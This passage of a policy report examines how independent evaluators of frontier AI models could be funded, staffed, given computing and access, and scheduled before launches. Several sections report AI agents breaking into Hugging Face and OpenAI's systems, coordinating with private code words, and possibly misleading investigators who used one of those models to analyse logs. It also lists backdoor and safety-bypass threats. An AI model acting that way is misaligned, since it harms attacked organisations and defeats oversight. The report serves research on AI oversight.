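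Adamczewski and Bloom don't say whether Epoch or OpenAI paid for Astra's usage. Epoch has other financial ties to OpenAI. OpenAI funded the original FrontierMath test, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page lists OpenAI as the only buyer of access to the programs that check answers to its separate set of open problems.

### The American programme

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) launched the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, or NAIRR, as a pilot in January 2024. It offers researchers computing, data and models from public bodies and from companies including NVIDIA, Microsoft and OpenAI. GovExec (2026) reported that the pilot was due to expire in January 2026 but that NAIRR is becoming permanent.

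NSF has awarded $35 million over five years to the San Diego Supercomputer Center to set up and run an operations centre for NAIRR (Bruch, 2026). NSF says the centre will run the national portal for researchers and coordinate the organisations that supply resources. The money pays for operations and management, not for research or new machines, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. NAIRR's capacity therefore depends on what its public and private partners contribute.

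Granted AI's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent*, a blog post from a company that sells help with grant applications, puts the network's combined capacity at about 3.77 exaFLOPS, or 3.77 billion billion calculations per second. At that speed, the network would need about ten months to perform 10²⁶ operations, the amount of training computation that brings a model under the Illinois law. Evaluating a finished model takes far less computing, but evaluators would share the network with many other users. The pilot served about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years.

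The NAIRR pilot was meant for researchers at universities, nonprofits and smaller institutions, according to GovCIO Media's *NSF Moves to Establish Permanent National AI Research Hub*, so American nonprofits such as METR and SecureBio might qualify. Granted AI says resources are allotted monthly, separately from NSF's grant competitions. A month's wait would suit a long study of an open model, but could be too slow for an evaluator just offered a few days with an unreleased one. NAIRR does not appear to reserve any resources for evaluating frontier models.

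### The British programme

The UK AI Research Resource (AIRR) consists of two supercomputers, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Zenith in Cambridge (UK government's *AI Research Resource*). Cambridge's earlier machine in the programme, Dawn, had 1,024 GPUs (University of Cambridge's *Access to Dawn*). UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public research funder, allots time through several routes. The figures below come mainly from Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI*.

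| Route | GPU hours per project | Period | Intended users or work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Up to 10,000 | Up to 3 months | UK-based researchers in any sector, including first-time users |
| Rapid Access | Up to 20,000 | Up to 3 months | Small and medium organisations registered in the UK |
| Innovator (closed January 2026) | 50,000 to 150,000 | 6 months | Work on national priorities such as health and clean energy |
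| AI Open Access (closed July 2026) | 50,000 to 1,400,000 | 6 or 12 months | Scientific priorities such as fusion and medical research |

Suppose an open model needs 16 GPUs and a commercial provider charges $2.50 per GPU hour, both figures invented for this example. The Gateway allowance would run the model continuously for 26 days and the Rapid Access allowance for 52, which is enough for a substantial evaluation. The Gateway time would be worth $25,000, more than the planned cost of one FrontierMath Erdős run, but the evaluator couldn't use any of it on Astra.

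The Gateway route suits evaluators best because it covers testing and benchmarking code as well as AI research. It provides no money, according to UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, so an evaluator would need other funds to pay its staff. Rapid Access supports products before they go on the market, so it is a poor fit for a nonprofit that doesn't sell any. The UK government states on its application page that all projects must take place in Britain and aim to benefit the country, so METR would have to carry out its project there.

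The larger routes were less suitable. AI Open Access offered enough time to run 160 GPUs continuously for a year, but ELIXIR-UK's *Access compute resource for AI x engineering biology research* does not list safety evaluation among the route's priorities. A virologist might have fitted a test of biological knowledge under engineering biology. The Innovator route had 2 million GPU hours for all its projects, according to UKRI, enough for 13 projects of the maximum size. As in the United States, no route seems to be reserved for evaluators of frontier models.

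Britain is also spending £76 million, including running costs until 2031, on four other research computers. Innovate UK's *New national computing resources to open doors for researchers* reports that two of them will use ordinary processors instead of GPUs. Those two machines could suit some evaluators' own tools, such as simulations and programs that check a model's answers.

### California's unfunded plan

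California has a timetable for a public computer but has not funded it. The state's 2025 AI safety law called for a plan for CalCompute, which was to support both AI research and safety testing, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. That part of the law takes effect only when the state provides funding, according to the legal text on CounselStack. StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources* (2026) reports that CalCompute was missing from the state budget after a review in May. An independent group has since organised the work, with the state agency's approval, and plans to report by 1 January 2027.

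In November the agency recommended that CalCompute give independent researchers the computing power to test advanced models. It would fund this through a surcharge on the fees that developers pay to independent verification organisations. At an illustrative rate of 5%, a $5 million audit would raise $250,000, about as much as Epoch's work with Astra cost. But California doesn't require developers to hire these organisations, so they could avoid the surcharge by not doing so. A levy on all large developers would be more reliable. The law would also let the University of California accept private donations if it hosted CalCompute, so developers could become important donors to the computing resource that evaluators use.

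### What the developer could see and stop

Public machines can't run closed models, so evaluators also need a way to pay for using them. A government could give evaluators grants for this, or developers could donate credits to a neutral body that decides which evaluators receive them.

| Source of computing | What it can run | What the developer can see | What the developer can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
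| Public machine | Open models and the evaluator's tools | Nothing, unless the evaluator shares it | Nothing once the weights are public |
| Public grant for usage | Closed models the developer sells | The questions and answers, unless a contract or law prevents it | The evaluator's account, but not the grant |
| Credits through a neutral body | The donor's closed models | The same, though the body could hide the evaluator's name | The account, or all future credits to the body |

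Public machines give evaluators the most privacy from developers. The agency that runs the machine could still refuse an evaluator more time, but it has no model of its own to protect. However, what an evaluator learns about an open model may not apply well to a closed one, and the most important tests often involve closed models.

Grants for usage would pay for work on those models, and a developer couldn't take away the money after a bad report. The developer could still close the evaluator's account, and a grant couldn't pay for access to a model that hasn't been released. The body awarding the grants would therefore need an agreement with each developer that guaranteed access and restricted what the developer could log. Without limits on logging, an evaluator such as SecureBio would risk revealing its secret questions to the developer every time it used them.

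The main objection to grants is that public money would go to very rich companies for the use of their products. The cost would be modest, though, since $7 million a year, as much as NAIRR's operations centre will receive on average, would pay for about 30 efforts the size of Epoch's work with Astra. Governments could recover the money through a levy, or require developers to charge evaluators only what it costs to run the model.

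Donated credits would cost the public almost nothing, and NAIRR already connects developers with researchers this way. If the neutral body opened accounts in its own name, a developer would find it harder to punish one evaluator, though it might guess from the questions who was asking. A developer angered by a report could still reduce its next donation, but that would hurt every researcher who relied on the credits and attract more attention than quietly cutting off one evaluator. A commitment to provide credits for several years would make such a reduction harder.

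## How the schemes compare on capacity, expertise, confidentiality and speed

Free computing time is of little use to an evaluator without staff to run the tests. Changing who pays or chooses the evaluator doesn't produce more experts, and most of the ten schemes would draw on the same small group. These experts also have to keep developers' secrets and finish before their findings are out of date. The table gives a rough judgement of how well each scheme would meet these demands, based on its record or, if it is untried, on its design.

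| Scheme | Capacity | Expertise | Confidentiality | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer pays (Accenture) | Largest potential workforce | Strongest on business use | Staff may also serve rival developers | Fast |
| Donors pay (METR) | Fewer than 50 staff | Strong but hard to expand | One small organisation holds several developers' secrets | Fast, if invited |
| Embedded without payment | Six people each from METR and Apollo | Grows with time inside | Deep access, mostly on the developer's equipment | In place before a launch |
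| Pooled fund | Could pay for more staff | As good as its list | Rotation spreads secrets to more organisations | Slower when the evaluator is new |
| Standards body | Would have to recruit | Could match industry pay | Early access to every developer's models | Up to 30 days |
| State licensing and audits | Creates demand before supply | Low bar to register in California | Illinois auditors may have to read documents on site | Yearly, whatever the launch date |
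| Insurers | Would hire outside evaluators | Used to pricing risk, new to frontier models | Insurer learns of faults that could lead to claims | Can withhold cover until tests end |
| Government institutes | Small teams, many models | Cleared staff, lower pay | Classified facilities | Fast under existing agreements, if staff are free |
| European Commission | Panel of 60, few testers | Broad, but limited by nationality rules | Can demand weights; still building secure sites in September | Slowest |
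| Public computing | Adds machines, not people | No change | High for open models | Monthly allocation in the US |

### Few evaluators, many releases

METR has grown quickly but is still small. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* described it as a 30-person nonprofit in the spring of 2026, and by October it had fewer than 50 full-time staff. FAR.AI was aiming for more than 30 researchers, and only some of Faculty's roughly 400 staff test models. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that the specialised nonprofits and government institutes together have a few hundred people working on frontier AI.

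Only about five companies develop frontier AI, but each may release several major models a year. OpenAI gave outside evaluators three to test in 2026: GPT-5.5 in April, GPT-5.6 Sol in June and Astra in late summer. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities by 11 November. If five developers each released four major models a year, an assumption based on OpenAI's pace, evaluators would have 20 to test.

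The British institute assessed 30 models in two years, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper for the defence think tank RUSI. At that rate of about 15 a year, the institute, which is the best-funded government tester, would miss a quarter of the 20. The comparison is crude, because an assessment may take anywhere from a few days to several months.

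Suppose each release needed six people for 20 business days in each of the five areas of risk in ARI's blueprint. That is 600 days of work per release. Twenty releases a year would take 12,000 days, which about 55 people could cover if each worked 220 days. A field of a few hundred could manage that if releases came at even intervals. But if three developers launched in the same month, 90 evaluators with the right specialisms would be needed at once.

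Many of those people already have other work. Besides its embedded assessments at Anthropic and OpenAI, METR is investigating incidents in which Anthropic's models broke into outside organisations' systems, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. If a pooled fund, a government and the Commission all wanted METR for the same month, only one of them could have its best team.

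Evaluators also need new tests as models become able to pass the old ones. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that a client had asked him for a harder hacking test based on unpublished software flaws. Each flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000 on the exploit market, where he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. A test with 20 such flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million for the flaws alone. A fund or government could buy such a test once and lend it to every evaluator it trusted, so money would relieve the shortage of tests faster than the shortage of people.

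### Pay and conflict rules

METR's chief executive, Elizabeth Barnes, told Business Insider that the organisation was short of talent, not money, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* METR's job postings offered up to $503,000 a year, about twice the highest salary on its 2024 tax return. CAISI's regular budget of $10 million would cover only 19 salaries of $503,000. Developers can also offer shares, which a nonprofit doesn't have.

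A new fund or standards body would compete for the same people. High salaries might attract some staff from developers, but they could also draw staff from METR or the British institute, which would not enlarge the field. The new money would add capacity only as fast as newcomers could learn the work.

Conflict-of-interest rules reduce the pool further, and their scope matters as much as their strictness. Suppose 40 people can judge whether a model is deceiving its overseers, and 30 of them have a recent tie to one of five developers, six to each. Barring those 30 only from assessing the developer they have a tie to leaves 34 candidates for each developer, while barring them from assessing any of the five leaves the same ten candidates for all of them.

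California's 12-month rule for registered auditors covers only ties to the developer they audit, while the Commission considers ties to any AI company. Under a rule that narrow, a former OpenAI engineer who still holds OpenAI shares could evaluate Google and gain from a harsh report. A sensible compromise would be to ban evaluators from holding shares in any frontier developer, where enough experts could comply, but apply the waiting period only to evaluations of a person's former employer.

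Evaluators could also divide the work so that each task needs fewer rare skills. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood Research, distinguishes producing facts, for example by running a hacking test, from judging whether the available facts support a conclusion about risk. He thinks the two may require very different skills and doubts that one organisation needs to do both. A fund could hire a virologist to run a test and someone else to judge the developer's argument that its safeguards are adequate. The second person might never need access to the model, which would also reduce the risk of a leak.

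### What developers fear from outside access

The RUSI paper is the most detailed account of the security risks in giving evaluators access. Hurel and colleagues drew on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts, including some from developers and evaluators. Google supported the project, but the paper argues for giving evaluators wider and more standardised access. It covers private evaluators of closed models and leaves out government regulators, so its ratings may not fit the Commission or a government institute.

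| Threat | What could happen | Some of the proposed safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Someone copies the weights, or trains an imitation on the model's answers | Secure computing environments, limits on queries, staff screening |
| Capability reconstruction | A rival learns enough about the training to build a similar model | Access only to what the task needs, contract clauses against copying |
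| Model manipulation | Someone alters the model, for example by adding a hidden backdoor | None listed separately, though isolated environments for retraining would help |
| Safety bypass | A method of defeating the safeguards reaches criminals | Agreed rules for disclosure, short testing windows |
| Accidental exposure | Someone leaves sensitive files where others can find them | Training, tools that detect leaks, a duty to report incidents |
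| Stolen credentials | An attacker logs in as an evaluator | Hardware security keys, monitoring for unusual activity |
| Lasting access | An account still works after the evaluation ends | Automatic expiry, a checklist for closing accounts |

Some of these threats are hypothetical, and most of the paper's examples didn't involve evaluators. The closest example is from 2023, when Meta gave approved researchers its LLaMA model and the complete weights ended up on a public file-sharing network. The severity ratings are based on published research, known incidents and the experts' judgement, not on a count of breaches during evaluations.

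The paper uses three levels of access:

- **AL1, or black-box access:** the evaluator sends the model questions and sees its answers, with only basic documentation.
- **AL2, or grey-box access:** the evaluator also sees some of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it gives to possible words, and may be able to retrain it on new data.
- **AL3, or white-box access:** the evaluator can examine the weights, architecture and training data, along with the developer's internal documents.

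Hurel and colleagues rate the ability to change a model's internals as the riskiest kind of access. They rate the risk of safety bypass as high even when an evaluator can only ask the model questions, since the evaluator may learn how to defeat the safeguards. Any useful test therefore carries some risk for the developer, but an evaluator who only needs to ask questions shouldn't get the weights.

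The Commission's right to demand a model's weights would give its experts AL3 access. METR has nearly that much access at Anthropic, but it can't see the architecture. The levels mainly describe access to the model and its documentation. They don't cover what METR hears from staff, such as when the next model is due. A rival might value that information as much as a training method.

### An evaluator with several clients

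Companies worry about using the same evaluator as their rivals because a thief who broke into it might find several companies' secrets. METR, for example, has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. For its May 2026 risk report, four developers gave it access to their most capable internal models and extensive non-public information, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

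METR (2026) disclosed two attacks. In March, attackers stole one of its keys for using public models and spent a substantial amount of its credits. In May, other attackers probed its systems and tried, without success, to reach internal data through an access point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that neither incident exposed sensitive information, but it treated both as near misses and increased its spending on security.

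Suppose five developers share an evaluator that has a 2% chance of a serious breach each year. There is then a 2% chance that all five lose secrets together. If each uses a different evaluator, each still faces a 2% risk, but an attacker would have to breach all five evaluators to get everything. The shared evaluator is also a more attractive target, so its risk may rise above 2%. Under rotation, a developer that changes evaluators every two years will have trusted three organisations with its secrets by the fifth year, so a fund that rotates evaluators needs strict rules on deleting data and closing accounts.

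Confidentiality is also at risk when the same staff evaluate competing developers. A researcher who learns an efficient training method while evaluating Anthropic's models can't forget it when she starts evaluating OpenAI's. An evaluator could keep a separate team for each developer, but METR has fewer than 50 staff. Dividing them among five developers would leave fewer than ten people per team on average, and the teams couldn't help one another when releases coincided.

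Developers may also fear being compared. Shlegeris argues that rankings pressure companies to behave better but make them less willing to share private information. He describes METR's May report as deliberately very hard to use for comparing companies. That may have helped METR get information from all four companies, but the report doesn't show which developer is the most dangerous. An evaluator could instead assume the worst about anything a company withheld. But when the ratings site AI Lab Watch gave Google a low security score for disclosing little, some Google staff thought the rating less credible.

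Some of RUSI's safeguards would give the developer back some of the control that a scheme takes away. A developer that screens an evaluator's staff can exclude a critic by calling her a security risk, and if it reviews logs of the evaluator's sessions, it can read secret test questions. A neutral body could instead screen staff once for all developers and hold sealed logs that the developer could open only with evidence of theft. Shared screening would also save time when a fund assigned an evaluator to a company the evaluator hadn't worked with before.

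### Days instead of weeks

Few testing times have been published, and the clearest come from SecureBio in 2026. It had access to early versions of GPT-5.5 for six weekdays and Astra for four, whereas AEF-1 suggests 20.

In July 2026, some other evaluators told Axios that developers were giving them much less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. They often had to share one connection to the model, with a cap on its use. If four evaluators who could each use the whole cap split it equally, five days of access would give each of them little more than one day's worth of testing. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, blamed both problems on the voluntary system, in which evaluators have to stay on the companies' "good side".

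The investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, shows that a short deadline can affect a finding. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research examined how OpenAI's agents had behaved. OpenAI first invited them for two days from 29 July, then asked them back twice, for a total of six days. *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, a New York Times article carried by The Indian Express, reports that they could read the agents' logs only in OpenAI's offices and stayed until ten each night.

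OpenAI eventually shared more than 1,000 very long transcripts. If the three investigators had each read for 13 hours a day, they would have had about 14 minutes per transcript. They wrote that reading everything themselves would have been "completely infeasible" in the time, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, relying heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They didn't notice the model lying to them but were not confident that they would have noticed if it had, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026).

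According to Mother Jones, Greenblatt wrote that the AI analysis was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Wijk called it "very credulous" because the rogue agents' own reasoning often swayed it. The agents' private code words also confused it. With more time, the investigators could have checked more of its conclusions against the transcripts.

The evaluators' view of the incident changed in important ways over the six days. They learned about the complex way the agents had organised themselves only on the last day, in mid-August. If OpenAI hadn't invited them back, they would have left after two days without knowing this, and might have published an honest report that left out one of the main facts.

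More time would not have removed every limit on the investigation, because OpenAI restricted it to the week of the attack, though the wider incident lasted two months. Shlegeris told the Times that the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own systems was probably more important than the part the investigators could study. OpenAI covered the whole period in its own report, but in less depth. The company called the collaboration an important precedent and said it would use what it had learned to better support future investigations.

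### Three weeks from final model to launch

Suppose a developer finishes a model on a Monday and plans to launch it three weeks (15 business days) later. The evaluator wants ten of those days for testing, half of what AEF-1 suggests, which leaves five for everything else. The timings below are assumptions chosen to show where delays would arise.

| Step, in business days | Direct hiring | Fund with a standing list | Government institute | Commission-appointed team |
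|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for information | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Choosing the evaluator and checking conflicts | 1 | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| Waiting for free staff | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Contract, screening and accounts | 2 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Testing | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Report and confidentiality review | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 15 | 20 | 20 | 38 |
| Days late | 0 | 5 | 5 | 23 |

Under direct hiring, the evaluation finishes on time because the developer picks a group it knows, with available staff and a familiar contract. The fund loses a week, mostly because the evaluator it draws from its list has never worked with this developer and has to be screened and given accounts. The institute already has an agreement with the developer, but its specialists are still testing a rival developer's model.

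The Commission's team would report more than a month after the launch, mostly because requesting information and appointing experts would take time. The delay would be longer if the Commission had to wait for the release before demanding access. Its powers are better suited to investigating a model already in use, because the findings would not be needed before a launch.

A developer under commercial pressure may not wait for a late evaluator. If it keeps to its launch date and the other steps take as long as before, the fund's evaluator and the institute each have five days for testing, and the Commission's team has none. If each day of testing had a 10% chance of revealing a dangerous ability, ten days would reveal it 65% of the time and five days 41%.

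### Contracts signed in advance and continuous assessment

Most of the delay comes from arrangements that can be made before the model exists. A fund could avoid this delay by assigning an evaluator for two years and completing the screening and contract at the start of the term. When the model was ready, the evaluator would need perhaps one day to set up accounts, ten to test and two to report. It would finish on day 13, as quickly as an evaluator the developer had hired on the same terms.

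The institute could finish on day 14 if the developer gave it enough notice to keep staff free. The Commission could save time by requesting information earlier and using a standing list and a finished test site. If it still allowed five days for appointment and objections, it would finish on day 19, four days late.

Contracts signed in advance would not leave enough time for 20 days of testing, however. Even the fastest evaluator would finish on day 23, so it could finish by launch only if it started before the model was final or persuaded the developer to delay.

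With continuous assessment, an evaluator could examine early versions during training and spend the last three weeks on what had changed. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) recommends reviewing a developer's test methods early, while there is still time to improve them. Evaluators who repeat the developer's tests usually concentrate on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a danger threshold. If repeating those tests on the final model took five days and writing the report took two, the evaluator would finish on day 7, after spending perhaps 40 days on earlier versions.

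The final check is still essential because a developer could weaken a safeguard or add a new tool in the last week. A contract could require the developer to report such changes and to allow extra days if they were large.

Continuous assessment can also catch harm before release. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal testing, so a test in the weeks before release would have come too late. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, has argued that public release is no longer the important barrier, because a capable model with bad aims could do damage during training.

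But continuous assessment needs far more people. Six evaluators for each of five risk areas at five developers would mean 150 people working inside companies all year, compared with about 55 for the 20-day tests of each release. Even six may be too few. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said of METR's team at Anthropic that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" (Global Security Mag, *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). He expects them to spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents.

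Developers and evaluators could reserve continuous assessment for hacking and loss of control, where a model can do harm before its release. Tests for help with biological weapons could stay closer to the release, because most people who might misuse a model that way don't have access before then. With two areas under continuous assessment and three tested at each release, evaluators would need about 93 people under the same assumptions, plus some spare staff for months with several releases.
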